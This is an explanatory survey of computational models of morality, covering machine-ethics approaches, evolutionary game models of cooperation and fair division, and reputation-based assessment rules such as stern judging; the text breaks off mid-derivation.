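# Computational models of morality: evolutionary, associative-learning and emotion-driven approaches

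## What a computational model of morality is

A computational model of morality is a program, or a set of equations a program could run, that represents some part of moral life, such as cooperation between strangers, the judgement that an act is wrong, or guilt after breaking a promise. Whoever builds the model has to specify its inputs, steps and outputs precisely enough for a machine to run it. Game theorists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all built such models. Much of their work falls under machine ethics, the study of how artificial agents could make moral judgements or act on them.

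Morality covers many things, so it must be clear which of them a computational model is meant to explain. *Computational Approaches to Morality* (2023), a handbook chapter, separates moral behaviour, judgements, emotions, sanctions and communication. Most computational work has been on moral decision making, which has also long been the main focus of philosophers. Models of moral judgement are rarer, partly because judging someone requires other abilities that are hard to model, such as working out what caused an outcome and what another person was thinking. Emotions and sanctions have received even less attention. A model that explains one part of morality may not help explain another. For example, a simulation can show how cooperation spreads without including agents that feel guilty about cheating.

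### Explaining, reproducing and guiding

People build these models for three purposes. One is to explain where moral behaviour came from. Modellers with this aim start with a population or a learner that has little or none of the behaviour, and describe a process that could have made it common. A modeller explaining fairness this way cannot start with a population already full of fair-minded agents.

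Other researchers want to reproduce the judgements that people make, so the natural measure of success is agreement with people. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* describes a design for an agent that learns from data on how people typically behave and then classifies acts as right, wrong or neutral. The philosopher Colin Allen discussed a working system, Delphi, in Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines?* A user types in a situation, and Delphi returns a verdict that a particular act is right, wrong or permissible.

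The last use of a computational model of morality is to guide an artificial agent. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) imagined a runaway driverless train with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other, and asked whether designers would want the control system to take that information into account. The people on the tracks would care where the train goes, not whether its software resembles human thought.

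A model can do one of these jobs well and be useless for the others. The encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality* makes the comparison with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 without playing chess the way people do. An ethical program could likewise be effective and teach us nothing about human ethics. Surveys of the field reflect this split. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) covers machines that act ethically, and identifies 49 papers describing 48 of them. It excludes simulations that merely show ethics emerging among artificial agents, as well as models of human moral decision making that lack an implementable description. Some researchers do hope to connect the jobs. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* proposes studying human moral cognition with principles from reinforcement learning (learning by trial, reward and penalty),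 then using the resulting psychology to design artificial systems.

The test in that title shows why reproducing human conduct may be a poor way to guide a machine. Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested it in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). A judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant acts, one by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. But people lie and break promises, and a machine that did so as often as people do might pass. Allen, Varner and Zinser noted that being indistinguishable from humans could therefore be too low a standard. Passing also wouldn't show that the machine had moral competence, which requires it to produce appropriate outputs because of the morally relevant considerations.

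### What people judge and what is right

Two questions underlie the trouble with the test, and they are easy to confuse. The descriptive question is what people judge or do in moral matters, and why. The normative question is what is in fact right, or what there is good reason to do. Suppose a model predicts without error which residents of a town will condemn marriage outside their religion. The model succeeds completely on the descriptive question, but a couple wondering whether their marriage would be wrong can learn from it only what their neighbours will think.

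Explaining and reproducing morality are descriptive tasks, but guiding an agent requires a normative choice. The designer has to decide which acts the agent should prefer, even if the decision is only to copy the majority.

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Artificial Morality* describes the classic version as the normative study of what perfectly rational, fully informed agents should do. Evolutionary modellers later asked instead which of many simpler agents would be selected. The entry adds that evolution generally selects what rationality prescribes, but this only weakly connects the two questions, because a rational choice can still be morally wrong. The entry's own example is overfishing, which is rational for each party but "morally defective because it is worse for all".

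Some philosophers object that bringing psychology into machine ethics confuses the ethics people have with the ethics they should have. Allen and colleagues replied that excluding psychology means taking a premature stand on open questions, such as whether the right emotional reactions are crucial to normal moral development. Their reply is reasonable but limited. Psychological facts may well determine what an agent needs to behave decently, but explaining a common judgement does not make it correct, and philosophers dispute what, if anything, would close the gap between facts and norms.

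### From programmed theories to bottom-up models

The most direct way to guide a machine is to write an ethical theory into it, which machine ethicists call a top-down approach. Wallach, Franklin and Allen define this in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* as taking a theory specified in advance, working out what computing it would require, and designing the algorithms accordingly. The theory might be the Ten Commandments or Kant's categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. It might also be utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

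Allen, Varner and Zinser considered both Kant and utilitarianism in their 2000 paper and saw poor prospects for programming either. A utilitarian program has to add up the consequences of each option, and the consequences of any act are endless. Drawing on that paper in 2006, Allen and colleagues concluded that key ethical principles appear to be computationally intractable, meaning that no feasible amount of computing would be enough to apply them. They also objected that the principles philosophers propose often lead to incompatible recommendations, or to none. Wallach and colleagues added that a program would need a lot of information about human psychology and the effects of actions, and would have to estimate whether it had enough to begin.

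Intractability may also count against the theories themselves, since humans cannot complete the utilitarian calculation either. Allen and colleagues asked how a theory that no one can compute could be sufficient guidance for people. One possible answer is to treat a theory as a standard for assessing acts rather than a procedure for choosing them. In the online discussion of Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen suggested a similar view, that the theories may mainly identify dimensions, such as overall well-being or respect for others, along which people evaluate an act afterwards. On that reading, intractability is a problem for programmers, but utilitarianism could still be true.

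*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) divided strategies for artificial morality into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, and discussed the criteria for success that suit each. Tolmeijer and colleagues count this as the first high-level classification of the field. Wallach and colleagues later defined a bottom-up approach as one that uses a prior theory, if at all, only to specify the task. Its method comes from evolution, child development or learning. A hybrid system would let an agent acquire its habits bottom-up and then check its choices against principles.

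In a reply to Allen, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy gave bottom-up methods some support by arguing that moral skill is not mainly a matter of following principles. People who understand the concept of negligence can recognise it case by case, even though no general criteria settle what counts as negligent, and tiny differences between two situations can change what is appropriate. Dancy thought that connectionist machines, networks of simple units that learn by adjusting their connections, might learn from past cases much as children do with guidance.

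Someone building a moral system from the bottom up still has to decide what it should aim at. Wallach (2007) asked how anyone would describe the survival of the "most moral" in artificial evolution. Evolving a program to win at chess is straightforward because the rules define winning, but nothing comparable defines goodness, so builders reintroduce their own moral views when they choose what to reward. Allen and colleagues pointed out a different weakness in imitating child development, which is not very reliable at producing moral human beings.

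Three families of models developed in this area, based on evolution, associative learning and emotion. The evolutionary work predates the label "bottom-up", and its founders wanted to understand cooperation rather than respond to the failure of programmed theories.

### Evolution and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In an evolutionary game model, strategies with higher payoffs spread further through a population. The best-known early example is a tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran and described in a 1984 book. He asked experts in decision theory and game theory to submit programs that would play the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another repeatedly. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's move. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row, with commonly used values in brackets.

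| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R (3) | S (0) |
| **You defect** | T (5) | P (1) |

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and the "sucker's" payoff, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates (T > R) or defects (P > S). So two players who each maximize their own payoff both defect and get P, although both would have got the higher payoff R if they had cooperated.

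Repeating the game can make cooperation score higher than defection. Tit-for-tat, which did well in Axelrod's tournament, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds with the payoffs above, two tit-for-tat players score 30 points each. A player who always defects scores only 14 against tit-for-tat, with 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Among constant defectors, however, tit-for-tat does slightly worse than they do, scoring 9 against each of them while they score 10 against each other.

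Axelrod also ran an evolutionary simulation on the results, using a form of the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. In a population that contains only tit-for-tat and constant defection, with the payoffs just given, tit-for-tat takes over if it starts with more than one seventeenth of the population and dies out if it starts with less. This supports the caution in *Artificial Morality* that Axelrod's result shows only that tit-for-tat is rational if enough others play it. The repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which no player gains by being the only one to switch. Universal defection is one of them, and nothing in the definition of an equilibrium identifies it as worse than the others.

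### Associative learning and the prediction error

Associative learning links acts, situations and outcomes that occur together. It happens within one agent's lifetime, while evolution works across generations, but both can operate in the same setting. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has different types of moral learning agents play repeated games like the Prisoner's Dilemma to study which behaviours develop from given preferences and payoffs.

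Many models in this family rest on one small rule:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the value the learner expects from an act, r is the outcome it receives, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The prediction error, r − V, is how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. Suppose a child attaches a value of 0.5 to sharing toys, shares them, and gets praise, which counts as r = 1. With α = 0.2, the new value is 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Each further round of praise raises the value by less, because the prediction error shrinks as V approaches 1.

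The arithmetic would be the same if the parents praised the child for bullying. The moral content of what such a learner acquires depends entirely on which actions receive a high r, which the rule does not specify.

### Emotion and appraisal

Emotion-driven models give an agent functional emotions, which the modeller defines by what triggers them and what they make the agent do, regardless of whether the agent feels anything. The usual trigger is an appraisal, in which the agent evaluates an event against its goals and standards. An agent that appraises its own act as a harmful breach of a standard might enter a guilt state, which makes it more likely to apologise or to hold back next time.

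LIDA, a software model of human cognition, is an ambitious example. It is based on the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars's theory that many specialised processes run side by side and coalitions of them compete for attention. The winning coalition broadcasts its contents to all the other processes, which help select an action. LIDA repeats this cycle five to ten times a second, and a hard decision takes many cycles. Wallach and colleagues proposed a design in which feelings could influence the selection alongside rules and virtues, but they acknowledged that no computer system at the time could make sophisticated moral decisions.

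Emotion fits the bottom-up label less neatly than evolution and learning do, because a designer can write the standards for appraisal by hand. Wallach and colleagues thought that even a top-down agent, programmed to follow duties or maximise utility, might need emotional intelligence. An opposing tradition, going back to the Stoics, sees emotion as a danger to good moral judgement. Wallach left the matter open, and asked whether computers with feelings would lose some of the advantages they have as computers.

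### Kinds of evidence

Researchers support claims about these models with evidence of six kinds, each suited to a different sort of conclusion.

- Mathematical models and simulations can show that a behaviour could arise and persist under stated assumptions, though, as *Artificial Morality* warns, a simulation can bury its assumptions where critics struggle to find them.
- Experiments on people can show whether human beings learn, judge or cooperate in the way a model predicts.
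- Trained systems can show how much of human moral judgement or conduct a learning procedure can pick up from examples or rewards.
- Built architectures can show that the parts of a theory fit together in a running program, and how an agent with those parts behaves.
- Tests of language models, the programs that produce text after training on large amounts of it, can show whether verdicts change when the morally relevant facts change and stay put when only the wording does.
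- Philosophical argument can establish what follows from such findings, including whether the causes of a judgement have any bearing on its justification.

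## Evolutionary models of fairness and cooperation

Axelrod's simulation showed that tit-for-tat takes over some populations and dies out in others, depending on how many players use it at the start. Philosophers have since used the same kind of model to study fairness. People who have to share a windfall usually split it equally, and these models describe how that habit could have spread among agents with no prior preference for equality.

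### How strategies spread

Suppose a fraction xᵢ of a population uses strategy i. Call the average payoff of those players fᵢ, and the average payoff of the whole population f̄. Under the replicator dynamics, the strategy's share in the next generation is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ × fᵢ / f̄

If 20% of players use a strategy and earn 10% more than the average, 22% will use it in the next generation. When the changes between generations are small, modellers often use a differential equation instead, in which the share xᵢ of players using strategy i grows at a rate proportional to xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), where fᵢ is the strategy's payoff and f̄ is the average payoff. Han (2022) points out in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that such equations assume very large populations. In small populations, chance also affects which strategies spread. Neither model can introduce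 a strategy that nobody uses, because a share of zero stays at zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2003) applies the rule to a Prisoner's Dilemma between players who meet at random. Cooperators and defectors then face the same mix of partners, so defectors always earn more and cooperators die out, whereas fairness has a better chance of evolving.

### Dividing a cake

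In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms describes two people who come across a chocolate cake that neither has a special claim to. Each writes down the percentage they want and hands it to a referee. If the claims add up to more than 100%, the referee eats the cake. Otherwise, both people get what they claimed. When experimenters asked people to divide a dollar, they all agreed on a fifty-fifty split.

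Self-interest alone doesn't explain why two players would divide a cake equally. If one player claims two thirds, the other does best by claiming one third, and then neither can gain by changing. The same is true of every pair of positive claims that add up to the whole cake, so equal division is only one equilibrium among many.

In Skyrms's evolutionary version, players from a large population meet in random pairs, and each has inherited a fixed demand. In the simplest case, modest players demand 1/3, fair players demand 1/2 and greedy players demand 2/3. The table gives the row player's payoff.

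| | Meets modest | Meets fair | Meets greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Modest** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Fair** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Greedy** | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each type starts with a third of the population. Modest players always get 1/3. Fair players get 1/2 unless they meet a greedy player, so they average 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Greedy players get their 2/3 only when they meet modest ones, so they average 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The population average is 8/27, so by the formula greedy players fall to a quarter of the next generation and the other two types rise to three eighths each. Fair players now meet fewer greedy ones and average 3/8, while modest players still get 1/3.

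| Generation | Modest | Fair | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 38.1% | 42.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 36.4% | 49.7% | 13.9% |

From here fair players take over completely. Modest or greedy newcomers then can't spread, because a modest one earns 1/3 and a greedy one earns nothing, while everyone else earns 1/2.

### The greedy–modest trap

Other starting points lead to worse outcomes. In a population that is half modest and half greedy, modest players always earn 1/3, and greedy players earn 2/3 half the time, which also averages 1/3. A fair newcomer gets 1/2 from modest players and nothing from greedy ones, for an average of 1/4. Fair newcomers therefore die out, and the population stays as it is.

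This outcome wastes a third of the cake on average, because two greedy players who meet lose all of it and two modest players leave a third unclaimed. Everyone would do better if everyone demanded half, but a few people who switch to demanding half would earn less, because fair players earn more than modest ones only when less than a third of the population is greedy.

In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) measured how often a population falls into traps like this. They ran a finer version of the game 100,000 times, with ten dimes to divide and a random starting mix of demands each time. Fair division took over in 62,209 runs. Another 27,469 ended with some players demanding four dimes and the rest six, and 8,801 ended with demands of three and seven. When they changed the number of coins, fair division took over in between 57% and 63% of runs.

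That is a rather weak explanation for a habit as regular as equal division. The percentage also depends on treating every starting mix as equally likely, and nobody knows which mix human societies started from.

The economist Peyton Young showed that, in theory, if players try out random demands rarely enough, the population will spend almost all of its time at fair division in the very long run. But getting there could take an enormous amount of time. Alexander and Skyrms calculated that for a population of 10,000 to escape from being stuck with demands of four and six, 1,334 of the players demanding six would have to try demanding five at the same moment.

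### Who meets whom

Skyrms's own remedy was to drop the assumption that players meet at random. If people tend to meet their own type, fair players benefit, because they get half the cake from each other, while greedy players get nothing from each other. The model represents this with a number e between 0 and 1. A player whose type makes up a share p of the population meets another of that type with probability

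p + e(1 − p)

At e = 0 meetings are random, and at e = 1 everyone meets only their own kind.

When e = 0.2, greedy players meet each other more often, so the mix settles at 62.5% modest and 37.5% greedy, where both types earn 1/3. A rare fair newcomer meets another fair player a fifth of the time and otherwise meets a random member of the population, for an average of 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 1/2 = 0.35. Since this is more than 1/3, fair players can now invade. By the same calculation, the trap disappears once e is above 1/6.

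D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, reproduced Skyrms's result in their own model, but they doubted that everyone would tend to meet their own type. Relatives may share a strategy and live near each other, but Skyrms wanted the explanation to cover learning and culture as well as genes. If people could choose their partners, fair players would look for each other, modest players would have no reason to care whom they met, and greedy players would avoid each other.

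When D'Arms and colleagues gave only the fair players a correlation of 0.2, the trap came back. Letting greedy players avoid each other to the same degree increased the range of starting points that led to the trap by about 67%. Lowering players' payoffs to reflect the effort of being choosy added roughly another 13%. Skyrms had suggested that the details of the evolutionary process were unimportant because fair division is so stable. These results are strong evidence against that suggestion, since a small change in who meets whom brings back the unfair outcome.

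### Bargaining with neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms used a more natural source of correlation, geography. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid. Each player bargained over ten dimes with each of the eight players around them, then copied the most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better. Fair division took over in more than 99.5% of runs. This took about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 for the replicator dynamics to settle down. It failed only when fewer than 17 players started out demanding five dimes.

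The grid model also used a different copying rule, so Alexander and Skyrms varied the neighbours and the copying rule separately. Fixed neighbours clearly made the difference. With them, fair division won 9,972 of 10,000 runs under one copying rule and 9,973 under another. When the program drew new neighbours at random in every generation, those numbers fell to 6,833 and 6,964.

Patches of fair players grow because of the payoffs at their edges. A fair player one row back from the edge has eight fair neighbours and collects 40 dimes. A player just across the edge who demands six gets nothing from three fair neighbours and at most 30 dimes from the other five, if they all demand four. Fair players at the edge therefore have no reason to copy the demand for six, and the patch grows. Someone who demands nine can do better for a while, collecting 45 dimes from five neighbours who demand one.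 But then the neighbours copy the demand for nine, get nothing from one another, and lose the territory they gained.

Alexander (2000) used a spatial model in *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* to reply to D'Arms and colleagues. *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* proves a condition under which fair division is sure to take over in such models. In a 2007 book, Alexander extended the simulations to other games and to networks of various shapes, and concluded that repeated interactions within a social structure are the key to our moral nature.

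The spatial models explain how correlation could arise without the modeller assuming it. However, players on the grid can't choose their partners, so greedy players can't seek out modest ones. Unlike real people, players also can't tell one type of player from another.

*Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2007) describes a model by Axtell, Epstein and Young in which each player carries one of two visible tags marking their group. In one possible outcome, players share equally within their own group, but when the groups meet, one group always demands two thirds and the other accepts one third. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) reports that once modellers add social groups, fairness is no longer the expected result and discriminatory norms often emerge. The same sort of process can therefore explain both equal sharing and a caste system, so an evolutionary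 explanation can't be what makes equal sharing just.

### Cooperating to produce something

Players in Divide-the-Cake don't have to produce the cake, but people usually must cooperate before they have anything to divide. Skyrms argues that every successful explanation of cooperation in a true Prisoner's Dilemma relies on correlation, whether the mechanism is kinship, repeated play or local interaction. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. With the same measure of correlation as before, e, cooperators earn more than defectors when e is above 1/2.

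Repeated play produces correlation because tit-for-tat players cooperate with each other and soon stop cooperating with defectors. As in Axelrod's game, a population of either tit-for-tat players or defectors is stable once established.

Game theorists call a game like this a Stag Hunt, because cooperating is best if others cooperate and defecting is best if they don't. Skyrms's example is two men side by side in a rowing boat with one oar each. If only one rows, the boat goes in circles. Since defection is also stable, the model leaves the origin of cooperation unexplained. Skyrms discusses three ways in which a few cooperators could get started:

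- They could recognise each other by a signal that defectors don't use.
- They could live in a cluster, with people further away seeing how well they do and copying them.
- They could learn over time whom to work with.

Kevin Zollman combined the two problems in *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation* (2008). Players first decide whether to cooperate, and bargain over the proceeds only if both do. Cooperation and fair division were both more likely in the combined game than in either game alone. One reason is that a person who could earn 0.4 by working alone would do better to leave the greedy–modest trap described earlier, where everyone averages 1/3 of the cake, but would do better to stay in a fair population, where everyone gets 1/2.

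Correlation can also favour harmful behaviour. Skyrms describes a strain of *E. coli* that makes a poison which kills other strains, although making it reduces the strain's own reproduction. The poisoners can't invade in a well-stirred beaker, but a clump of them can take over in a dish, where bacteria interact with their neighbours. Biologists call this spite, because the poisoners lower their own fitness to harm others. Skyrms notes that punishing people who break the rules is also spite in evolutionary terms when it lowers the punisher's own fitness.

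### When the bargainers differ

In Divide-the-Cake the two players are in identical positions, so few people would dispute which division is fair. Fairness is harder to judge when their positions differ. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains over having no agreement, while the utilitarian solution maximises the sum of their gains. Suppose two people share a studio for a day, and each hour is worth twice as much to one of them as to the other. The utilitarian solution gives that person the whole day, while the Nash solution splits the day equally.

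The philosopher Justin Bruner has obtained evolutionary results that favour the Nash solution in one bargaining model and the utilitarian solution in another. A 2021 study models two populations of musicians, the "Matthews" and the "Lukes", who each want to play while the other is quiet. The Nash solution was the most likely to evolve, and for one set of payoffs it meant that the Matthews gave up playing altogether. A 2018 study added a preliminary stage in which the players negotiate over which agreements to consider. An analysis of which strategies could resist invasion once they were common favoured the utilitarian solution. Evolutionary models can therefore support different solutions as fair, depending on the bargaining procedure.

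### Agents that read each other's programs

The agents in Peter Danielson's *Artificial Morality: Virtuous Robots for Virtual Games* (1992) were computer programs that could inspect one another before moving, so an agent could base its move on how the other would respond to it. According to the encyclopedia entry also titled *Artificial Morality*, early researchers doing this kind of work expected ethics to solve problems that game theorists consider impossible, such as cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

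One such agent, the conditional cooperator, cooperates with anyone who will cooperate in return. Another, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only if the other agent would otherwise defect, so it exploits unconditional cooperators. With the payoffs from Axelrod's game, both get 3 when they meet their own kind and 1 when they meet a constant defector. But a reciprocal cooperator gets 5 from an unconditional cooperator, while a conditional cooperator gets only 3. Reciprocal cooperators therefore do best wherever there are unconditional cooperators, which is a problem for the view that virtue includes kindness to the naive.

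Inspection can also go on forever if each program works out its move by running the other. An agent can avoid this by comparing the text of the two programs and cooperating only with exact copies of itself, but it will then refuse to cooperate with cooperative agents whose programs are written differently.

Danielson later moved from hand-written agents to evolving populations, and compared altruism with reciprocity. According to the encyclopedia entry, simulations in this field commonly give more importance to reciprocity and fairness and less to altruism, which can't solve common social dilemmas on its own.

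People can't read each other's intentions nearly as well as Danielson's agents could read programs. Skyrms's point about the Prisoner's Dilemma also applies here. Players who can base their choice on the other's strategy are no longer playing the ordinary one-shot game, so their success doesn't refute the argument for defecting in it.

### Do the assumptions fit human prehistory?

A model showing that equal sharing can spread explains why people share equally only if its assumptions resemble the conditions in which sharing developed. D'Arms and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that our ancestors often faced situations structured like the game. They doubt that people in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago, often divided windfalls by submitting sealed claims to a referee.

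The bargaining game is more plausible when read more loosely. Hunters who can't agree on how to share a carcass may argue until it spoils, or fight so hard that the meat is no longer worth having. In *Reply to critics*, Skyrms (1999) argued that the game applies widely to social exchange and is at least as important as the Prisoner's Dilemma for a theory of the social contract. But D'Arms and colleagues noted that hunting partners usually know each other, so the looser reading makes random meetings less plausible and brings back the problem of greedy people who choose their victims.

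Skyrms's original model defines the cake as a quantity of Darwinian fitness, meaning expected offspring, which the players can divide and transfer. But real food doesn't convert into offspring at a constant rate. Suppose a third of a carcass gives a hungry person 80% of the reproductive benefit that two thirds would, and half a carcass gives 90%. Fair players would then do better than modest ones only if fewer than one player in nine was greedy, whereas the original model required fewer than one in three. Inheritance also matters, because with sexual reproduction children need not have the same strategy as either parent, and the stable outcomes can be quite different.

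Modellers can avoid these biological problems by treating the process as cultural. Han and Pereira, in *Evolutionary Machine Ethics*, distinguish models in which players copy whoever wins the most from models in which the winners produce more copies of themselves. Alexander and Skyrms favour the cultural reading for bargaining, in which people imitate strategies in proportion to their success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that payoffs in a cultural model no longer stand for offspring, so they need an interpretation suited to the case. The cultural reading is more plausible for a habit like splitting a dollar, but it needs evidence that people can see how well others are doing and that they copy successful people rather than, say, their parents.

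Even a model with realistic assumptions would explain only part of our concept of justice, since its players can demand half without any sense that half is fair. Skyrms claimed only to have begun explaining the concept. He also accepted that an evolutionary account of the social contract "does not tell you what to do", unlike the theories of John Rawls and John Harsanyi, who asked what rational people would choose if they did not know which position they would occupy.

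## Evolutionary models of how people judge one another

In one branch of evolutionary game theory, players label one another good or bad and help only those they consider good. Of all the evolutionary work, this comes closest to modelling moral judgement. The players in the cake-cutting models demand a share and copy whoever does well, without judging one another.

### Helping people who help others

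Tit-for-tat works only if the same two players keep meeting, but people also help strangers they will never see again. One explanation is indirect reciprocity, which Nowak and Sigmund (2005) sum up as "I help you and somebody else helps me" in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*. People who help others gain a good reputation, which leads others to help them.

Modellers use the donation game to study how people judge one another. Each round pairs two random players, a donor and a recipient. The donor can give up an amount c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything. The same pair never meets again, so the recipient can't repay the donor or retaliate. The simplest discriminating strategy is to help unless the recipient has a bad reputation.

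Discriminating is advantageous only if players know enough about each other. Suppose everyone discriminates, a donor knows the recipient's reputation with probability q, and donors give unknown recipients the benefit of the doubt. Discriminators help each other, so each gains b − c over one turn as donor and one as recipient. A lone defector never helps and receives b only from donors who don't know about the defections, which averages b(1 − q). Discriminators therefore do better when q > c/b, the condition that Nowak and Sigmund give. If b is five times c, donors have to know the recipient's reputation more than a fifth of the time.

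Reputation is another source of the correlation that Skyrms thought cooperation needs, because help goes mostly to helpers. But the population also needs an assessment rule, which determines who counts as good based on what they did and to whom.

### One refusal under three rules

Nowak and Sigmund (1998) introduced image scoring, one of the simplest assessment rules, in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*. In its simplest version, donors gain a good reputation by helping and a bad one by refusing, whoever the recipient is.

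Suppose Sam recently refused to help a neighbour and has a bad name. He now needs help from Ruth, whose name is good. Ruth discriminates, so she refuses, and under image scoring she gets a bad name too. With b = 5 and c = 1, refusing saves her 1. But if she needs help before she has a chance to restore her name by helping someone, another discriminator will refuse her, and she will miss out on 5 because she punished Sam. That discriminator then gets a bad name as well.

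Under image scoring, a discriminator who refuses to help a player with a bad reputation damages her own, so she would do better to help him. Players who help everyone keep their good reputations and can therefore spread among discriminators, but defectors can easily exploit them. *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (Sigmund, 2012) explains that cooperation can last for some time in such a population, but random shocks eventually lead to constant defectors taking over. *A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003) concludes that image scoring can't support indirect reciprocity at all once players make errors.

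The obvious fix is to distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. Under simple standing, a donor gets a bad name only by refusing someone good. Ruth therefore keeps her good name whether she refuses Sam or helps him. Under stern judging, she would lose it by helping him. The table adds a fourth rule, shunning, under which anyone who deals with a bad person gets a bad name.

| | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
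|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | good | bad | good | bad |
| **Simple standing** | good | bad | good | good |
| **Stern judging** | good | bad | bad | good |
| **Shunning** | good | bad | bad | bad |

Sam can regain a good reputation under any of these rules by helping someone good. Under simple standing and stern judging, he can also regain it by refusing to help another bad person, which Sigmund finds rather odd.

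### The leading eight

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004), in *How should we define goodness?*, searched systematically for rules that work. An assessment rule could take account of whether the donor helped, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own reputation. Each has two possible values, which makes eight situations. A rule assigns good or bad to each situation, so there are 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. Players also need an action rule that determines whether they help, given the two reputations. There are four combinations of reputations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 action rules and 256 × 16 = 4,096 pairs of assessment and action rules.

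Only eight of the pairs kept a population cooperating and also kept out players who acted differently. These "leading eight" judge donors the same way in five of the eight situations. Helping a good person always makes the donor good, refusing a good person always makes the donor bad, and a good donor who refuses a bad person stays good. Image scoring fails the last requirement. The eight differ only in how they judge a good donor who helps a bad person and a bad donor who either helps or refuses one. Only simple standing and stern judging ignore the donor's existing reputation.

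In *The leading eight*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006) attributed the success of these rules to four traits. Players who use them are nice, because they cooperate among themselves, and retaliatory, because they punish defectors and treat the punishment as justified. They are also apologetic and forgiving, so a player with a bad reputation can regain a good one.

This search tests strategies only against invaders that act differently, because everyone in the population uses the same assessment rule. As Sigmund points out, a strategy that survives it might still be invaded by players who use a different assessment rule. When some players use simple standing and the rest use stern judging, neither group has an advantage.

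In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) made assessment rules compete by simulating 64 tribes of 64 people, each tribe with its own randomly chosen rule. When two tribes came into conflict, the loser's rule shifted towards the winner's. Stern judging emerged repeatedly under every kind of conflict they simulated. They attributed its success to its simplicity, since every encounter offers exactly one good move and one bad move. But they assumed that everyone in a tribe accepts the tribe's rule and hears the same verdict on everyone else, and these assumptions matter a great deal.

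### How complicated a rule has to be

In *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018) tested whether judging someone well requires knowing a lot about their past. They added a fourth piece of information, the recipient's previous reputation, which doubles the number of situations to 16 and raises the number of possible assessment rules to 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

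They measured a rule's complexity by writing the shortest logical formula for "the donor is good" and counting its terms:

- Image scoring has a complexity of 1 ("the donor helped").
- Simple standing has a complexity of 2 ("the donor helped, or the recipient is bad").
- Stern judging has a complexity of 4 ("the donor helped and the recipient is good, or the donor refused and the recipient is bad").

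The most complex rules have a complexity score of 32. In simulations with 50 players, stern judging produced cooperation in more than 90% of encounters, and no more complex rule did better. Only about 0.2% of the 65,536 rules reached 90%. Simple standing had sustained cooperation when players had fewer strategies to choose from, but it no longer did. Santos and colleagues concluded that it failed because it gives a good reputation to people who help someone persistently bad.

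They also saw signs of stern judging in experiments where infants preferred characters who had harmed those who hindered others. This evidence is suggestive at best, because harming a wrongdoer is different from declining to help one.

Adults may judge one another by an even simpler rule. In the experiments that Nowak and Sigmund reviewed, people who had justifiably refused to give money to a defector became more likely to give in the next round, as if to make up for it. They seem to have expected others to count the refusal against them, as image scorers would. Sigmund adds that eBay's ratings support a high level of honesty even though they ignore the reputation of the customer who leaves the rating. So the rule that does best in the simulations may not be the one people use.

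### When people disagree about who is good

In all the models so far, the whole population shares one opinion of each person. Real people see different things and misread some of them. Suppose Ruth wrongly believes that Sam is bad, while everyone else thinks he is good. She refuses to help him, believing this is right, and everyone who sees it condemns her. If Ruth instead helps Sam, then under stern judging an observer who wrongly thinks he is bad will condemn her for it. The disagreement about Sam becomes a disagreement about Ruth, which will affect how people judge whoever deals with her next.

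Sigmund gives a rough calculation of where this leads. Let h be the share of other people whom a typical player considers good. Treat players' opinions as independent of one another, which is nearly true if each player sees few interactions. Under stern judging, an observer approves of donors who help someone the observer considers good or refuse someone the observer considers bad. If donors never fail to give help they intended to give, opinions settle where

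h = h² + (1 − h)²

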